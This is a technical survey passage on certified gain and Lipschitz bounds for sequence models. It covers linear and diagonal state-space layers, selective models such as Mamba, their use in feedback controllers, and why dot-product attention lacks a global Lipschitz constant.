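A certificate for a plain recurrent network has to cover every slope the activations can take at every step. Many newer sequence models move the nonlinear functions out of the feedback loop, which makes the recurrent part easier to certify. In selective state-space models such as Mamba, the input sets how fast the state decays, so changing the input changes the recurrence. Attention replaces the hidden state with a growing record of past inputs.

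### Linear layers with static functions between them

The simplest state-space layer is a linear system with no activation in its loop:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ,  zₜ = C xₜ + D uₜ.

The layer then applies a static function μ to zₜ and usually adds its own input to the result. Because the recurrent part is linear, its ordinary and incremental ℓ2 gains are equal. It contracts exactly when every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. An LMI without a multiplier gives the exact gain of this linear part, because there is no activation to describe.

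If the linear part has gain γ and μ has Lipschitz constant ζ, the layer's output changes by at most γζ + 1 times the change in its input, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The bound for a stack of layers is the product of these factors, so three layers with γ = ζ = 1 have a bound of 8.

The product of the gains doesn't account for layers amplifying different signals. For example, without the added inputs, the system xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + uₜ has a gain of 5 for constant inputs, and xₜ₊₁ = −0.8xₜ + uₜ has a gain of 5 for inputs that alternate in sign. The product is 25, but if the first system feeds the second directly, the gain is only 1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8. Placing an absolute value between them can restore the gain of 25, because when the signal alternates in sign, the absolute value turns a constant change into an alternating one, which the second system amplifies. A proof that uses only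 the Lipschitz constant of μ therefore can't give a better bound than the product.

*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) uses this product to build a trainable architecture. Each layer has its own gain and Lipschitz constant, which may change during training. A linear encoder and decoder surround the stack, and the parameterization rescales the decoder so that the whole product equals a prescribed bound. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the other parameters without constraints.

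### Dense and diagonal layers

The harder step is to parametrize linear systems so that every choice of the free parameters gives a gain of at most γ. Massai and colleagues give two constructions. The first requires the layer's state, input and output to have the same size n, which does not restrict the data because the encoder and decoder change the dimensions. It covers almost every such system with gain up to γ, but its A matrix is dense, so a computer must simulate the time steps one after another.

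In the second construction, A is diagonal with complex entries λ = exp(−exp(μ) + i exp(θ)), where μ is a free parameter, not the static function. These entries have magnitude below 1 for any real μ and θ. The construction fixes a diagonal certificate P, scales D so that its largest singular value is below γ, and divides the freely chosen input and output weights by a factor that makes the gain LMI hold. Because A is diagonal, steps can be combined in parallel, so a sequence of length T takes about log T rounds instead of T.

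Requiring P to be diagonal excludes some systems whose states partly cancel in the output. In one example, two states receive the same input and are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.8 at each step, and the output is their difference. Under a constant input of 1, the states settle at 10 and 5. The system's gain is 5, but no diagonal P can prove a bound below about 10.6, so a two-state layer of this kind with a prescribed bound of 10 can't represent this system.

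Massai and colleagues observed the same limitation in training. They fitted both kinds of layer to a linear system with eight states and a gain of 3, using prescribed gain bounds from 1 to 12. The dense layer had a much lower error at every bound. Its gain reached 3 once the bound was slightly above 3, while the diagonal layer's gain stayed well below 3 even at a bound of 12.

They then put both layers into the same three-layer network and trained it on the Cascaded Tanks benchmark, which records the water level in two connected tanks that can overflow.

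| | Dense layers | Diagonal layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,358 | 1,385 |
| Test error (root mean square) | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 0.430 ± 0.140 |
| Training time | 83 s | 13 s |

These errors would place the two networks roughly 6th and 16th among the published entries for the benchmark. The overall gain was trainable in this experiment, so the results do not show how much a tight bound would reduce accuracy. The static functions were also gated linear units, which normally multiply a linear function by a sigmoid of another linear function. Such a product has no global Lipschitz constant, so an incremental gain bound cannot hold. An ordinary gain bound still can, because the product is never larger than the output of the first linear function.

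A gain bound also limits how strongly a layer can retain old inputs. If a layer has one state with decay factor λ and D = 0, its gain is |CB|/(1 − |λ|). With a gain bound of γ = 3 and |λ| = 0.995, |CB| is at most 0.015. The response to a pulse of size 1 is therefore at most 0.015 at first and about 0.0055 after 200 steps. Later layers have to amplify this weak signal while keeping the network within its overall gain bound.

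Training also has to find eigenvalues near the unit circle, and the starting values matter. For the dense layer, Massai and colleagues give starting values at which every eigenvalue has size √(2s/(3 − s)), where the user picks s between 0 and 1. At s = 0.99 the size is about 0.993. The diagonal layer allows a separate choice for each eigenvalue. In tests on systems with decay factors up to 0.995, random starting values were especially harmful for the dense layer, while the diagonal layer was less sensitive to them. These tests used sequences of only 64 steps, over which a factor of 0.995 reduces a signal by just 27%. The data therefore contained little information about the slow decay, which makes good starting values more important than they would be with longer sequences.

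### Using the bound in a control loop

Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, use the diagonal layers in a feedback controller. If the plant has a gain of at most γ̂ and the controller has a gain below 1/γ̂, the small-gain theorem guarantees a stable loop. The designer can fix the controller's bound and then train the controller on any objective. The formal guarantee requires a proven upper bound on the plant's gain, and Zakwan and colleagues point out that estimates from simulation are typically lower bounds.

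Zakwan and colleagues trained a three-layer controller to steer four wheeled robots past obstacles to their goals. A semidefinite program gave a gain of 18.573 for the robots, so they limited the controller's gain to about 0.054. In the plotted simulation, the robots reached their goals without colliding, and they report that the limit caused no appreciable loss of expressivity.

The stability guarantee is doubtful for the robot model as printed. That model adds each movement to the robot's current position, so a brief command to drive forward moves the robot permanently. Its output energy then grows without limit, as it does for a neuron whose state never decays, and the gain is infinite. The value of 18.573 was presumably computed for a robot with a stabilizing inner controller, or over a finite horizon.

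### When the input sets the transition

Mamba, an architecture by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, computes part of its recurrence from the current input. Each block contains many scalar recurrences, or cells, each with a fixed decay rate λ > 0. With the exact discretization, one cell is

xₜ = aₜ xₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ) cₜ,  aₜ = exp(−λΔₜ).

Small networks compute the timescale Δₜ > 0 and the target cₜ from the input to the block. A large Δₜ moves the state most of the way to the target, and a small one leaves it nearly unchanged, so the network can learn to ignore an input. The gates of a GRU work similarly but also depend on the hidden state, which is a large part of why the GRU conditions are so strict.

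For a fixed input sequence, two runs of a cell have the same aₜ and cₜ, so the gap between them is multiplied by aₜ at each step. After T steps, the gap is exp(−λ(Δ₁ + … + Δ_T)) times its starting size. If every Δₜ is at least some Δ_lo > 0, the cell contracts at rate exp(−λΔ_lo).

Mamba computes Δ = log(1 + eᶻ) from an input-dependent number z, so Δ is always positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the decay rate λ is 1 and the inputs make z = −t at each step t = 1, 2, …, the values of Δ sum to about 0.52, and the gap between two states driven by the same inputs never falls below 59% of its starting size. Bounded inputs rule out such a sequence by keeping Δ above a positive lower bound, but that bound may be too small to be useful.

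The effect of changing the input is harder to bound, because the input changes aₜ, which multiplies the state. Let λ = 1 and let both z and the target equal the input u. The cell then becomes xₜ = (1 − s(uₜ))xₜ₋₁ + s(uₜ)uₜ, where s is the logistic sigmoid. Two runs first receive the same large input M, which brings both states close to M. One run then receives 0 and the other a small δ. Since s has slope ¼ at zero, the next states differ by about (M/4 − ½)δ. The factor multiplying δ grows without limit as M increases, so the cell has no finite global incremental gain. Any incremental bound has to assume limits on the inputs and states.

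### Energy arguments for selective models

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, study continuous-time selective SSMs whose matrices may jump from one input to the next. They separate the signal that selects the matrices from the signal that drives the state, although in Mamba both are the same input.

Zubić and Scaramuzza mainly use a quadratic storage function V. Suppose V grows no faster than the product of the driving input and output, minus β|x|² with β > 0. Without a driving input, V then falls at a rate of at least β|x|². If V also lies between two positive multiples of |x|², the state decays exponentially, whatever the selection signal does. They also prove input-to-state stability with respect to the driving input when one linear matrix inequality holds uniformly for all admissible selection values. This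 result bounds the state of each run but does not compare runs with different inputs, because their selection signals also differ.

Requiring one storage function ½xᵀQx for every selection value is a strong condition. With a real state and output Cx, it forces C = BᵀQ for each selection value, whereas Mamba computes B and C with separately trained weights. If Qv = 0 for some direction v, then Cv = 0 for every selection value, so no later input can make that part of the state visible in the output. Zubić and Scaramuzza call this irreversible forgetting. They present the condition as sufficient and do not claim that trained Mamba models satisfy it.

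For practical use, Zubić and Scaramuzza derive a discrete-time LMI for the Mamba recurrence, evaluate it at sampled inputs and add its largest positive eigenvalue to the training loss as a penalty. On seven forecasting datasets with four prediction horizons each, the penalty reduced the average violation by about 92% in all 28 cases and changed the error on clean data by less than 0.018%. The LMI gives no guarantee while violations remain, and even if it holds at every sampled input, other inputs are unchecked. Zubić and Scaramuzza say the criterion does not certify the full network, which also contains normalization, residual connections and routing. The penalty also did not make forecasts more accurate when they added noise, spikes or gaps to the data.

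### Measuring the timescale on a log scale

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove a bound for comparing two runs of one cell with different inputs. Mark the quantities of the second run with a tilde (~). The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The timescales of the two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every step, so |log Δₜ − log Δ̃ₜ| ≤ ρ.
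- The targets differ by at most η.
- The second run's targets and starting state are at most M in size.

The gap between the states is then, at every step, at most the larger of its starting value and

E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The bound contains neither the sequence length nor a floor on the timescale. Subtracting the two updates shows why. The gap eₜ = xₜ − x̃ₜ satisfies

eₜ = aₜeₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)(cₜ − c̃ₜ) + (aₜ − ãₜ)(x̃ₜ₋₁ − c̃ₜ).

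The last term contains the product of a changed transition and the state. Its second factor is at most 2M, because the state is always a weighted average of values of size at most M. For the first factor, note that the function 1 − e⁻ʸ is concave and zero at y = 0, so multiplying y by e^ρ multiplies the function by at most e^ρ. Hence |aₜ − ãₜ| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − aₜ), and altogether

|eₜ| ≤ aₜ|eₜ₋₁| + (1 − aₜ)E.

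The new gap is at most a weighted average of the old gap and E, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. When the timescale is tiny, old errors barely decay, but the cell also adds little new error.

An earlier analysis by Cao and colleagues, also from 2026, measures changes in the timescale additively and loses this balance. If λΔ is 0.0001 and changes by 0.01, the transition changes by 99.5 times the weight 1 − aₜ. Such errors can add up, and the resulting bound grows linearly with sequence length unless the timescale has a floor.

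For ρ = 0.1, M = 1 and η = 0, the theorem bounds the gap by 0.21. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 2tanh(0.05) ≈ 0.10, so the theorem's bound is at most about twice the smallest valid bound. In their construction, the target alternates between M and −M, and the second run responds more slowly to one and faster to the other. A numerical search found no larger gap, but they have not proved that none exists.

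In a Mamba block, layer normalization provides the M that the theorem requires. It confines the input vector to a bounded set, and interval arithmetic propagates that set through the following operations to give a range for each target. Humphries and Midgley computed bounds of this kind for two small models they had trained on one day of stock order-book data. One model kept Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other computed Δ with Mamba's own function. The table gives the bound on the change in the first block's output per unit change in its normalized input.

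| Timescale | Log-scale bound, any length | Additive bound, 5,000 steps | Additive bound with floor, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.001 and 0.1 | 9.3 × 10⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁸ |
| Mamba's function | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

The additive bound was tighter for at most the first eight steps in the model with a limited timescale, and never in the other model. The smallest guaranteed timescale in the other model was about 10⁻²¹, so the floor made no difference at any tested length.

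All of these bounds are too large to be useful. A bound of 9.3 × 10⁶ means that an input change of one millionth might move the output by about 9. The bounds were 300,000 to 3 million times larger than the changes that gradient attacks found. The output gate together with the last projection was the largest source of slack in every block, followed by the recurrence. Most of the slack comes from taking the worst case over all possible inputs at each stage. When Humphries and Midgley instead followed a small perturbation around one recorded input, their bound was at most 12.7 times the change that the attack found. The log scale made almost no difference there, because the timescales were known.

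They list what the results exclude:

- The theorem covers scalar cells with a real transition between 0 and 1. It does not cover Mamba-3, whose state update is complex-valued.
- Released versions of Mamba use a different input term, λΔₜ in place of 1 − aₜ. The extension to this case needs an upper limit on Δ and has a larger constant.
- The computed bounds cover one block and its normalized input. Humphries and Midgley do not combine blocks, and the normalization itself can be very sensitive: they measured a factor of about 653 at a constant input.
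- The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. For an input change of 10⁻⁶, single-precision rounding errors could exceed the certified state change in about half of the cells. A transition can even round to exactly 1, and the theorem then no longer applies.
- They did not certify a released language model.

### Mamba in a predictive controller

Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026), in *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, use Mamba to predict a plant's response over the next 10 to 20 steps, and a controller uses those predictions to optimize the plant's inputs. In simulation, the controller stabilized an oscillator from all 100 starting points tested. It also controlled a real two-rotor laboratory device, with an average computing time of 0.038 seconds, just under the sampling time of 0.04 seconds.

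They do not prove that the closed loop is stable, and leave this to future work. They point to a 2026 framework that would prove stability if the plant and the predictor were Lipschitz continuous and the prediction error were proportionally bounded. For the predictor, they sketch why each operation in Mamba is Lipschitz on a bounded range. They note that showing the product of two Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz requires the extra assumption that both are bounded, which is the same problem as in the one-cell example above. They do not compute a Lipschitz constant.

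Cevaal and colleagues reset the hidden state to zero before every prediction, so their predictor maps a fixed number of inputs to a fixed number of outputs. A stability proof for the loop could therefore use a Lipschitz bound for 10 or 20 steps instead of contraction for all time. With noisy measurements, an LSTM that kept its state tracked the reference more closely than Mamba did after an initial period. They suspect that the reset makes Mamba more sensitive to errors in the measured starting point.

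### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Attention computes each output as a weighted average of the inputs, which its users call tokens. In the simplest form, output i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ uⱼ,  with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(uᵢ · uⱼ).

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Three scalar tokens, 0, M and −M, illustrate this when no trained matrices are applied. The first token gives all three equal weight, and its output is 0. If it moves to a small δ, the weight of M rises and that of −M falls, and its output becomes about δ(1 + 2M²)/3. This is about 67δ for M = 10 and 6,700δ for M = 100, so no constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change for all M. In practice, trained matrices first multiply the tokens, but the argument is the same. Much as in the selective cell,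 a change in the input changes the weights, which multiply values of unlimited size.

They also proposed a variant that has a finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance −|uᵢ − uⱼ|² and applies the same matrix to both tokens. A token's score with itself is then always 0, the highest possible, and distant tokens receive exponentially small weights. In the example, the weights of M and −M are about e^(−M²), which shrinks faster than the factor M² grows. Their bound for this variant still grows with the number of tokens.

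Dot-product attention is Lipschitz if the tokens stay within a fixed distance of zero. Castin, Ablin and Peyré showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2024) that for n tokens the Lipschitz constant is at most of order √n, and that it does grow at this rate for moderate n. The √n appears when all n outputs give nearly all their weight to the same token. Moving that token by δ then moves every output by about δ, so the combined change has Euclidean norm of about √n δ.

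The growth eventually stops because the scores in the simple form above lie between −R² and R². A single token can keep more than half of the weight only while n is below about e^(2R²) (about 3,000 for R = 2 and 66 million for R = 3). For longer sequences, Castin and colleagues give bounds that do not depend on n. Layer normalization keeps the tokens within a fixed distance R of the origin, but a bound for the whole network must also include the sensitivity of the normalization.

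### A growing context and a fixed window

A certificate that holds for all time usually relies on a storage function of the state. The state of an attention layer consists of every token so far, since the next token may attend to any of them. After 10,000 tokens with 64 entries each, the state has 640,000 entries, and a quadratic storage function on it would have about 200 billion free parameters. The state also grows at every step, so no single LMI covers all steps.

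The influence of old tokens need not fade exponentially either. If all scores are equal, the output is the running average of the inputs. By Hardy's inequality, its incremental ℓ2 gain is 2 over sequences of any length. But a change to the first token changes the output at step t by 1/t as much, and 1/t decays more slowly than any exponential. Attention can therefore have a finite gain without fading at a fixed exponential rate, as contraction requires.

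If the layer attends only to the last w tokens, its state is a delay line that drops each token after w steps, so it is automatically contracting. The attention is a static function of that state. If this function has Lipschitz constant L over the permitted tokens, the incremental gain is at most L√w, because each input change enters w windows. This bound does not grow with sequence length. For a plain average over w tokens, L is 1/√w and the bound is exactly 1.

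The window also helps a solver, because in a stack of r attention layers with windows of w tokens, each output depends on at most r(w − 1) + 1 tokens, or 46 for three layers with windows of 16. If the layers use only relative positions, one 46-token query, plus shorter queries for the first steps, covers runs of any length. Unlike the window argument for contracting networks, this approach needs no allowance for older inputs. The solver still has to bound the exponentials and products in the attention weights, as verifiers already do for the gates of an LSTM. The network also loses access to anything that has left the window.
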